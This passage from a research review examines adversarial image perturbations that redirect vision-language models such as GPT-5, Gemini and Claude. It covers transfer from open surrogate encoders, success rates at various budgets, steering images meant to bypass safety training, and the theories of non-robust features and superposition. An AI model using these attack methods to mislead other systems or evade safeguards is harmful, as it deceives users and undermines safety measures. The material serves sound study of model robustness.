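An answer that counts as a success may contain only part of the target scene, as the keyword counts for GPT-4o showed. Stricter thresholds for the similarity rating show how common this is. Li and colleagues applied them to M-Attack on GPT-4o with 1,000 images, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy applied them to their own attack on three later models with 100 images each.

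| Model | Source of the test | 0.3 or more | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more | 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Li and colleagues | 86.8% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

Keyword counts for the three later models are consistent with this. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gave each target three keywords. Depending on the model and the version of the attack, 73% to 91% of answers matched at least one keyword, but only 10% to 22% matched all three. Human ratings support the looser successes, though. Three people read 300 of the answers without knowing the automatic ratings and judged by majority vote that 77.7% described the target, close to GPT-4o's 79.3%.

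Their examples suggest that a single dominant subject transfers well. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described a perturbed image of a panda as a dog, and one of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. Other answers may mix the target with the original image. When a photograph of a dog was perturbed towards a set of craft tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported leatherworking tools "laid out on grass". The tools came from the target, but the grass may have come from the original photograph. In another case, the attack moved a scene with a duck towards a rusty metal object partly submerged in water, and the water would suit the original scene too.

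If this kind of mixing is common, the perturbation may work by making the model interpret shapes already in the source image, such as a wing or a ripple, as parts of something else. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy analysed one perturbation that fits this idea. It made a model describe a butterfly on pink flowers as a train in a rocky canyon. When they amplified the perturbation, its pattern followed the butterfly's wings, the petals and the stem, which is evidence against it being a faint picture of a train laid over the photograph. But this is a single example, and some of the match with the butterfly comes from their method, which puts more of the perturbation into regions that affect a model's description.

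### Whether the structure is a picture

Perturbations that transfer may contain a faint picture. One reason to think so is that attacks work better when the perturbation must share two properties of ordinary pictures, which have content in many parts of the image and tolerate changes in light and colour. Averaging out the quirks of individual networks also left patterns that people could name, at least for classifiers.

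Finding structure in these perturbations is weak evidence about adversarial perturbations in general, because the methods that produce them select for structure. A perturbation made on one network can look like noise and still fool that network. The perturbation budgets are also large. Compressing a photograph into a range from −16 to +16 leaves about one-eighth of its contrast, which may be enough for a model or an attentive person to make it out. At 4/255, where most attacks on the latest models fail, only about one thirty-second would remain. High success at 16/255 may therefore be evidence only about how models respond to faint pictures, and not about changes that people cannot see.

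Only 13% of GPT-4o's answers match every keyword under M-Attack, which is also hard to reconcile with the perturbation containing a complete picture. This is the weakest of the objections, because a person shown a very faint photograph would miss details too. It is impossible to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the perturbation without knowing how many keywords GPT-4o matches when it describes the unaltered target, and how similar two of its descriptions of the same target are.

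The most direct way to separate the two explanations is to add a faint copy of the target to the source, within the same budget and without any optimization. If closed models then describe the target about as often as they do after an attack, a faint picture is enough to explain why the attacks work. If they rarely describe it, the optimized perturbation must contain something that the copy lacks.

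Experimenters could also repeat the recognition test of Menn and colleagues with the targeted perturbations that redirect current models. People and the closed models would each see the amplified perturbation on a grey background and choose the target from a list. If the models chose correctly and people did no better than chance, the perturbation would contain a pattern that the models can use but people cannot. The test should include several budgets and perturbations made on a single encoder.

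A third control is to mirror the perturbation or add it to a different photograph. A faint picture of an elephant should still look like an elephant after either change, but a pattern that works by changing how the model interprets one particular butterfly's wings should fail on a photograph of a pizza.

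## Why one perturbation works on models built separately

GPT-5, Gemini and Claude come from different companies, but all three described the same perturbed image of a panda as a dog. The attackers had computed the perturbation on open encoders, so the closed models must share something with those encoders.

Models built separately may still contain the same encoders, or encoders trained on much the same pictures and captions. It would then be unsurprising that a perturbation made for one model works on another, and this would be poor evidence about vision in general. Alternatively, networks that learn from pictures may come to rely on the same features whoever trains them. A weaker possibility is that the models all give the same answer to an image but compute it in different ways. These explanations are compatible, and the experiments only partly distinguish between them.

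### Similar encoders and training data

Open models allow a direct test because their encoders are known. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, uses the CLIP encoder ViT-L/14. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs so that LLaVA's captions would no longer fit. They repeated the attack with different surrogates, using both their own method and the earlier VT-Attack, at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. A judge model checked whether each caption still fitted, using only the original photograph.

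| Surrogate encoder | *Grounding-Driven Attack* | VT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LLaVA's own) | 55.4% | 46.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 36.6% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP | 34.2% | 28.4% |
| DINOv2 | 19.6% | 19.2% |

Perturbations clearly transfer better between similar models. With the newer method, success fell by a third when the surrogate was a different CLIP encoder, and by nearly two-thirds when it was DINOv2, which was trained without captions. The judge might have rejected some of the captions in the bottom row even without a perturbation. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which describes an attack on shopping agents, reports a similar decline in a preliminary test, where the attack succeeded 82% of the time on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT.

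Perturbations can also transfer between models that don't share an encoder. Zhang, Bai and colleagues made perturbations on CLIP ViT-L/14 that succeeded on 39.0% of images with Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% with InternVL3, which have their own encoders. They succeeded on only 16.6% with GPT-4o, which suggests that GPT-4o does not contain that encoder in anything like its public form. Making the perturbations on three CLIP encoders, with random changes to the image during the search, raised the rate on GPT-4o to 80.0%.

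Shared training data is harder to rule out. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) kept every encoder used for evaluation out of its large pool of surrogates, but those encoders could still have been trained on the same pictures as the surrogates. The big training collections all draw on the public web, and the companies behind the closed models probably do too.

### Signs of shared features

If perturbations transferred only because encoders are similar, a perturbation would not need to depend much on the picture it alters. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They computed perturbations on real photographs, on random noise, and on the average of all the images in a dataset, which is a blur with no recognisable content. They then added all of these perturbations to real photographs.

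All three kinds of perturbation worked on the CLIP surrogate. Those made on noise or on the blur transferred fairly well to a CLIP model with a different architecture, but weakened much more on ALBEF and TCL, which are outside the CLIP family. So a perturbation seems to have one part that exploits traits common to the surrogate's family, and another that depends on what is in the picture and transfers to more models.

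Comparing the models' gradients is one way to check this. An attacker who follows the surrogate's gradient also raises the other model's loss if the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. Yu and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradients agreed more closely with those of ALBEF and TCL when the search had started from a real photograph.

Comparing where models attend gives more confusing results. Zhang, Bai and colleagues used attention maps to pick the 20% of image patches that mattered most to each model, then measured overlap by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in either. The overlap was 0.156 between SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14, but only 0.112 between LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, which is LLaVA's own encoder. Two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.111, so by this measure LLaVA and its encoder agree about as much as chance would predict.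 That is hard to believe, so attention maps are probably a poor guide to what a model uses.

The overlap with LLaVA rose to 0.223 when the researchers instead marked the patches that contributed most to CLIP's match between the picture and a written description of it. Concentrating the perturbation on those patches also improved transfer, from 31.2% to 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 35.4% to 41.2% on InternVL3. This fits the older finding that perturbations of image classifiers did most of their damage on the object, and it is evidence that different models depend on the same parts of a picture. But two models can both depend on a dog while one uses the shape of its ears and the other uses the texture of its fur.

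Mixing surrogates with different training also helps. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced MPCAttack, which combines CLIP with DINOv2 and InternVL3. It redirected four closed models 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 47.7% for the best earlier attack tested. The rates ranged from 88.0% on GPT-5 to 8.2% on Claude 3.5, so the surrogates apparently had much less in common with Claude 3.5 than with GPT-5. MPCAttack also changed the search objective, which may account for part of the gain.

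### The same function computed differently

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, showed that two networks can be equally vulnerable to every perturbation of an image even if their internal vectors look nothing alike. Suppose a network turns an image x into a vector φ(x) of H numbers and computes its output, say a score for "dog", as a weighted sum of them:

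f(x) = w · φ(x).

Now take any invertible matrix Q and build a second network with the internal vector φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights w̃ = Qᵀw. Its output is

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x).

The two networks give the same score to every image, including perturbed ones, so any change an attacker makes to the pixels changes both scores by the same amount.

The result is different if the attacker leaves the image alone and adds a vector δ to the internal representation. The first network's score then changes by w · δ, while the second network's changes by w̃ · δ = w · Qδ. These changes are equal for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which is almost never true for an arbitrary Q. For example, each representation might consist of two numbers, with evidence for a dog stored in the first number in one network and in the second number in the other. Raising the first number then changes only one network's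 score.

Gupta and colleagues then let Q be a random rotation, possibly with a reflection. For a given length, the most damaging δ points along w. The share of the damage that carries over to the second network is

R = w · Qw / |w|²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and a randomly rotated copy of it. R is negative as often as it is positive, so the attack is as likely to move the second score the wrong way as the right way. In a space of many dimensions two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and the average size of R is about

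√(2/(πH)).

For H = 4,096, a common width for language models with seven or eight billion parameters, this is about 0.012, so the effect on the second network is typically little more than 1% of the effect on the first. Their bound on larger values puts the chance of even a 10% effect, in either direction, below three in a billion.

In the attacks on closed models, the attacker compares embeddings but changes only pixels. Each encoder then computes its own embeddings of the perturbed source and the target. Rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged. So if one encoder's embeddings were a rotated copy of another's, a perturbation that brought the source close to the target in the first encoder would bring it equally close in the second.

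However, the proof assumes what needs explaining, which is that the two networks already agree on every possible image, including perturbed ones. Training pushes separate networks to agree on ordinary pictures, but not obviously on pictures that no camera would take. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation.

It is also doubtful that the two networks in the proof use different features. Their internal vectors hold the same information in different coordinates, so if one network can extract a property of the image with a weighted sum, the other can too. Two networks would clearly use different features if they reached similar answers by responding to different properties of the image, like the two shoppers who judge bananas, one by colour and the other by smell. A perturbation that affected only one network's features would not transfer to the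 other.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the contrast on trained networks. They trained ten copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The copies differed only in their random seed, and each reached about 95% accuracy. They then took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the attacked networks assign all 20 images to another chosen class.

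Pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the copies left out of the search as on the attacked ones. Perturbations added to the vectors at an inner layer worked on the attacked copies but rarely on the others. Those added at the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the copies had not yet diverged much at that depth. Larger budgets made the perturbations more effective on the attacked copies but did not improve transfer.

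This supports the proof's contrast between pixels and internal vectors. It can't show why the copies responded alike to perturbed pixels, because all ten had the same architecture and training images, and may well have learned the same features.

### Changing what a model sees and steering what it does

Adversarial images that change what a vision-language model perceives transfer well to other models, but images optimized to steer its behaviour, for example to make it disregard its safety training, have mostly failed on models other than the ones they were made on. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich attribute the difference to perceptual representations that many architectures share. On their account, images that change perception leave the model's behaviour intact, and its answer reflects what it perceives, even though that perception is wrong.

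*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) supports this reading. Its attack makes a model identify one object as another, for example a cat as a dog or a book as a clock, and does so consistently whether the model is writing a caption, naming the contents of a region or locating an object. A perturbation that exploited only the way a model writes captions would probably not carry over to the other tasks. The effect can also extend to systems that do not describe images. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search a photograph of Donald Trump perturbed towards Elon Musk, it returned results about Musk.

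Gupta and colleagues use their proof to explain why steering images failed to transfer between models. In models that join an encoder to a language model, the small network connecting them represents images in its own coordinates. Just after this network, no two of the models they compared represented the same photographs in similar ways. To the language model, an adversarial image is therefore much like a vector added to its internal activations, and such vectors should not transfer. Tests on language models alone fit this explanation. Vectors optimized to change behaviour transferred between variants fine-tuned from one model, whose internal vectors had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, but hardly transferred between independently developed models, where the similarity was below 0.05.

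As it stands, this explanation implies that images that change perception shouldn't transfer either, since they pass through the same connecting networks, but they do. Perhaps this is because developers train each connecting network to handle the vectors that ordinary pictures produce. If a perturbation moves the panda's embedding to where a dog's would be, every model can process the result as it would process a dog. A steering image may have to produce vectors unlike those of any ordinary picture, and models could easily respond to these differently.

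Gupta and colleagues also had a harder goal, a single steering image that would work with any request. They say it is unclear which difference between their tests and more successful ones was decisive. Their tests covered only models with a separate connecting network.

### Agreement among models and agreement with people

Transfer shows that separately built models give some images the same answer, one that a person would reject. This is strange support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the models disagree with people in these cases even though their convergence with each other extends well beyond ordinary photographs.

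The models' agreement is also weaker evidence that they use the features people use, because they learned in similar ways from similar pictures and captions. Similar training could have led them to those features or to any other pattern that happens to predict captions.

Many digital cameras detect the infrared light from a television remote control, which people cannot see. Cameras from different makers will all correctly show the remote as lit, but their agreement does not show what human eyes respond to. The perturbation on the panda could likewise be a real pattern that models detect and people do not. It could also be a faint dog that people would recognise if it were stronger. Testing more models would not settle which it is, because the models would agree in either case.

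## The account from predictive features that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT argued that ordinary photographs contain faint patterns that help predict what the photographs show. They proposed that image classifiers learn these patterns because training rewards any feature that predicts the label. People miss the patterns, much as they miss infrared light that a camera detects. On this account, an attacker who reverses the patterns changes the classifier's answer but not a person's.

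This account is the main source of the idea that models recognize images by features alien to people. The evidence for such features is good in small image classifiers but only indirect in vision-language models.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, cats and dogs, and write the label y as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if, for some ρ > 0,

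E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ,

where E is the average over labelled images. In other words, f tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done their worst to every image. For some γ > 0,

E[ min_δ y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

where the minimum covers every perturbation δ within the budget. A useful feature is non-robust if the second average is negative, which means that the attacker can reverse the feature's relation to the label.

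In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) showed that if a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values with weights a_i, the attacker can lower this average by (ε Σ |a_i|) / σ. The numerator is the worst-case shift of a linear unit, and σ is the sum's standard deviation.

Suppose that photographs of cats contain a fixed pattern that raises some pixel values by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, that photographs of dogs contain the reverse, and that the values otherwise vary independently by about 0.2. Nobody would see the pattern. But adding the values that the cat pattern raises and subtracting those it lowers, across all 150,528 values in an image, gives about +1,505 for cats and −1,505 for dogs, give or take 78. This total separates cats from dogs almost perfectly, so its usefulness is close to the maximum of 1. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change each value by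 0.031, three times the size of the pattern, which lowers the usefulness to about −2.1. Each cat image then contains the dog pattern at about twice its natural strength. Real pixels don't vary independently, but the example shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained classifiers on images whose labels looked wrong. They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects.

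"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which researchers first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image, they then chose another class, computed a small perturbation that changed the classifier's output to that class, and changed the label to match. For example, a picture of a cat might be perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier from scratch on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

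The budget limited the overall length of the perturbation, √(Σ δ_i²), to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 2/255, well below the budgets that work best on closed models.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
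| Perturbed towards the next class in the list and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A person who learned from the images in the last row would call every cat a deer and get every test photograph wrong. The new classifier got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs right and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. It must have learned something from the perturbations that is also true of unaltered deer. When Ilyas and colleagues instead made the perturbations using a classifier trained to resist them, a new classifier trained on the resulting images got 5.8% right and gave the shifted label to 65.5%, much as a person would.

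The ImageNet scores are harder to judge because dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes that were grouped into nine broad ones. On a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 58%. The relabelled training sets did not favour that answer, but CIFAR-10 is the clearer test because guessing scores 10% there.

### Training on images without the fragile features

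If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make a classifier more robust even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the help of a classifier that had been through adversarial training. For each training image x, they started from an unrelated image and altered its pixels until the robust classifier's last internal vector, g, nearly matched its vector for x:

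minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖ over images x_r.

The result, x_r, kept the label of x and contained the features that the robust classifier used. Anything left over from the unrelated image had no connection with the label. These images looked like x to people. (*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) similarly reports that images reconstructed from the embeddings of robust CLIP encoders keep the original content.) As a control, the researchers made a second set with an ordinary classifier, and those images looked more like the unrelated starting image.

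| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, length 0.25 | Under attack, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images made with the robust classifier | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images made with the ordinary classifier | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

The second row shows that changing only the images can make a classifier much more robust, so the vulnerability comes partly from the data. But adversarial training was far more effective, which suggests that the data are not the only cause.

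Later tests support the same conclusion. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on similar images and attacked it with a stronger set of methods, which could change each value by up to 4/255. Its accuracy under attack was only 12.4%. This limit allows longer perturbations than the original test did, so the figures are not directly comparable. However, networks that learned from such images by methods other than ordinary classification had almost no robustness.

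### Whether the classifiers learned from visible traces

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019, together with the researchers' answers. One worry was that a perturbation towards "deer" might contain a faint trace of a feature people also use, such as a brownish tint. The new classifier could then have learned from the tint.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) tested this with ten features that small perturbations provably could not reverse. A simple classifier that used only these features, trained on the images with random new labels, got 23.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs right, so visible traces probably explain part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. Trained on the images with shifted labels, it got only 6.8% right, worse than guessing. Goh's ten features were crude, so the test may have missed some traces. But any robust features in the shifted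 set should mostly have pointed to the wrong class, so the 43.7% is much stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a classifier can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it mislabelled. A new classifier trained on those images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the normal test set. Wallace argued that the errors contain information about the first classifier's features, which the second classifier can partly recover.

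Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed and said that this was their own hypothesis. A classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs may call a horse on grass a frog, and another classifier trained on that mistake can learn the same association. This is a fair answer about how the learning works, but people can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels does not prove that the features are invisible. The case for invisible features depends on the small size of the perturbations and on the results with shifted labels.

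### Fragile features and faulty measurements

The formal definition has a flaw that matters for the question of shared concepts. Goh pointed out that one can mix a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. Suppose a network measures the shape of a cat's ears, but its measurement also responds to a meaningless pattern of dots. The measurement predicts the label because of the ears, and an attacker can reverse it because of the dots. The definition counts this as a useful, non-robust feature, even though the only information it contains about cats is information that people also use.

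Engstrom and colleagues accepted the point about the definition but argued that their experiment rules out this case. If the perturbations had reversed only the meaningless dots, the new classifier would have learned from the images with shifted labels to associate cats' ears with "deer", and it would have failed on unaltered photographs. Their argument seems right, and it makes the experiment more informative than the definition. At least some of the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary photographs.

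Other perturbations apparently contain no such patterns. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that fool one classifier f but leave ten others, f_1 to f_10, unaffected. The search minimised

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x + δ, y),

where L is the classification loss, t the wrong class and y the correct one. At 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The new classifier got 2.5% of the unaltered photographs right and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned from what was visible and almost nothing from the perturbations.

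In the same experiment with an ordinary attack, Nakkiran's classifier gave the shifted label more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues, who used a different budget and classifier, found the opposite. How much a classifier relies on fragile features therefore seems to vary a good deal with the set-up, even on the same photographs.

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which fragile features could hardly matter. The images were all black or all white with slight noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. A simple rule could classify the images correctly even under perturbations of 0.9, on a scale where black and white are two units apart. But when a network was trained until it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised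 those labels.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations work through useful features. Memorised errors can also cause vulnerability, and *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes that the way networks pack features together is another cause. Engstrom and colleagues also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations neither transferred nor taught a new classifier anything useful, as their account predicts. In their own tests with five network designs, transferred perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from the images with shifted labels.

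Perturbations that redirect the outputs of GPT-5 or Claude transfer between models, so they are more likely to reflect shared predictive features than perturbations that work on only one network. However, people may be able to see some of those features.

### Whether the features help other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues argued that a real feature of images should be useful to networks however they learn. They made images containing only the robust or only the non-robust features that classifiers use, and trained four kinds of network on them. One learned from labels. The other three learned to match altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), fill in missing patches, or remove noise. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's internal vectors and compared its accuracy with the same method's accuracy on natural images.

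On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the network trained on labels reached 64.5% of its normal accuracy with the non-robust images, but the contrastive network reached only 7.4%. With the robust images, they reached 88.0% and 77.5%. On CIFAR-10, the worst result among the four methods was 30.7% of normal accuracy for non-robust images and 79.1% for robust ones. Non-robust features from a contrastive network also transferred poorly to a network trained on labels. In one CIFAR-10 test, another contrastive network learned from these features and reached 60.0% accuracy, but a network trained on labels reached only 18.7%.

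Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training and not "real" features. The first claim is well supported, but the second depends on an unusually strict idea of what is real, because the classifiers of Ilyas and colleagues recognised unaltered photographs using what they had learned from the perturbations. Training a network to fill in missing patches also does little to make it represent a pattern too faint to affect the result, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

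Still, the finding matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. If many kinds of training had converged on the same features invisible to people, those features would be serious alternatives to the ones people use. In these tests, the features useful to every kind of network were mostly the robust ones.

### Indirect evidence from CLIP-style encoders

CLIP's training on captions partly resembles both labelling and contrastive learning, but Li, Wang and colleagues did not test it. More recent studies of CLIP are consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account but do not confirm it.

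*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compared versions of LLaVA with different robust vision encoders. Perturbations transferred well among the CLIP-based encoders and within another family, but not much between families, even when the models had the same language model. We would expect this if each family had learned its own fragile features, but defects shared within a family could also explain it.

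In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations made on ordinary CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA with robust encoders, while those made on one robust encoder transferred better to the others. The robust encoders' resistance is weak evidence that adversarial training replaced the features the perturbations exploited, because these encoders resist most kinds of small changes.

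The perturbations that fool CLIP also depend on fairly fine detail. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removed progressively coarser detail from ordinary, noisy and adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and found that the adversarial effect depended on medium and high spatial frequencies. These frequencies could well contain patterns that people overlook, but the paper did not test whether those patterns predict anything about ordinary photographs. The perturbations that redirect closed models may be different, because many survive strong compression and coarse colour.

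A more direct test would repeat the experiment with shifted labels on image–caption pairs. Researchers would perturb each photograph towards the caption of another, pair it with that caption, and train a new CLIP model on the mismatched pairs. If the model matched unaltered photographs with their correct captions, the perturbations would have to contain patterns that predict captions. The test should use budgets of both 4/255 and 16/255, because a faint but visible picture could explain success at 16/255.

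### Same labels, partly different grounds

On this account, a classifier and a person can apply the concept of a deer to the same ordinary photographs while relying partly on different features. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". A classifier that answers "deer" to a perturbed cat is responding to a pattern that does go with deer in ordinary photographs, so the answer has a basis in evidence.

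An ordinary classifier relies only partly on features that people do not use, and the experiments do not show that it ignores ears and tails. The adversarially trained classifier correctly classified 90.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.3% for the ordinary one, so features that resist small perturbations are enough for most of the task. A classifier that uses both kinds of feature can still be misled by a change to one kind, just as a shopper who judges bananas by colour and smell can be misled by a fake smell.

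A model can use an unfamiliar feature without having an alien concept. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that non-robust features are useful for prediction and suggests that people may miss them because they see less sharply or cannot grasp patterns spread over a whole image. A bank's machine may check a note's magnetic ink while a cashier looks at the portrait, but both checks are meant to establish whether the note is genuine. The machine's concept would be foreign only if it counted anything with the right ink as a genuine note, whatever else was wrong with it. But a classifier comes close to doing this when it labels an obvious cat a deer because of a faint pattern.

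## The account from features packed into too few dimensions

A classifier that labels a perturbed image of a cat as a deer may be responding to a faint pattern that is associated with deer. Or it may rely on antlers, as a person does, but compute the wrong value for them because it stores antlers in the same numbers as many other features. Researchers call this superposition. The network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap, and on this account adversarial vulnerability is a by-product of that compression.

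### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent three features: a trunk, a wheel and a feather. Each feature has a direction in the plane, and the layer's vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Two features don't interfere with each other if their directions are at right angles, but no third direction in the plane is at right angles to both. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where the three directions are 120° apart, so the cosine between any two is −1/2.

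The network reads a feature by measuring how far the vector extends along that feature's direction. If the image contains only a trunk, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for the trunk and −1/2 for each of the other two features. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings, so the network recovers all three features exactly from two numbers. The readings are wrong when the image contains more than one feature. A trunk and a wheel, each with strength 1, give readings of only 1/2 each, and all three features at equal strength cancel out, which leaves the same vector as an empty image.

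So the arrangement works well if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements in ordinary training. They trained networks to compress five features into two numbers and rebuild them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

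Larger layers have far more room for features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. ResNet-18 scores the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vector of 512 numbers, so at least some of its class directions must overlap.

### How small overlaps add up

Let h be the layer's vector, v_i the direction of feature i, with length 1, and a_i its strength. The reading for feature j is then

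v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from all the other features, each weighted by its overlap with feature j.

In 512 dimensions, two random directions overlap by about 0.035 on average, ignoring the sign. An unrelated feature with strength 0.1 therefore shifts the reading by a negligible 0.0035. But suppose an attacker changes a hundred unrelated features by 0.1 each, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively. The reading shifts by

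100 × 0.1 × 0.035 = 0.35.

If the signs were random, the typical shift would be only about 0.044. Coordinated small changes to features add up, just as tiny pixel changes do in a linear unit. A network can learn a threshold that removes the amount of interference found in ordinary images, but coordinated changes can push interference above that threshold.

The hundred changes, which together have a length of 1, act on the target feature indirectly. An attacker who made a change of the same length directly to that feature would shift its reading by 1, but the picture would then contain something like a real trunk. Interference can raise the reading for a trunk in a picture that has nothing like one.

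A model could therefore have the same features as a person and still make these mistakes, like the shopper who judges bananas by colour but wears flawed glasses. But the account doesn't require humanlike features, because the formula is the same whether feature j is a trunk or a pattern that nobody can see.

### Toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their small networks with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. The networks' vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

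Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggesting that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compressed 100 features into 20 numbers. By varying how often the features were present, they produced 30 networks with different amounts of superposition. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to the attack of Elhage and colleagues, with a correlation of about 0.99. A gradient attack showed the same trend, except for a dip where the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

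In a test of the reverse effect, adversarial training made the networks store fewer features per dimension. Many of these networks were also more robust than their feature count would predict, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) ran experiments that help answer the objection that a network with more features simply gives an attacker more things to change. Their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first appeared in 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their network receives numbers that count as evidence for different classes, passes them through a narrow layer, and has to name the class with the largest total. The right answer is known for every possible input, so they could count an attack as successful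 only if it changed the network's answer without changing the right one.

For this network, the best perturbation of a given length for moving the answer from class s to class t is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer and w_s and w_t are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. Perturbations found by gradient search matched this formula with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between the two scores is exactly this vector.

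The comparisons between layers of different widths are better evidence. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions to 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, despite the extra classes. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When the researchers forced one class's direction to be perpendicular to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not affect that class's inputs. Overlap between directions is enough to cause the vulnerability, at least in toy networks.

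### Image classifiers

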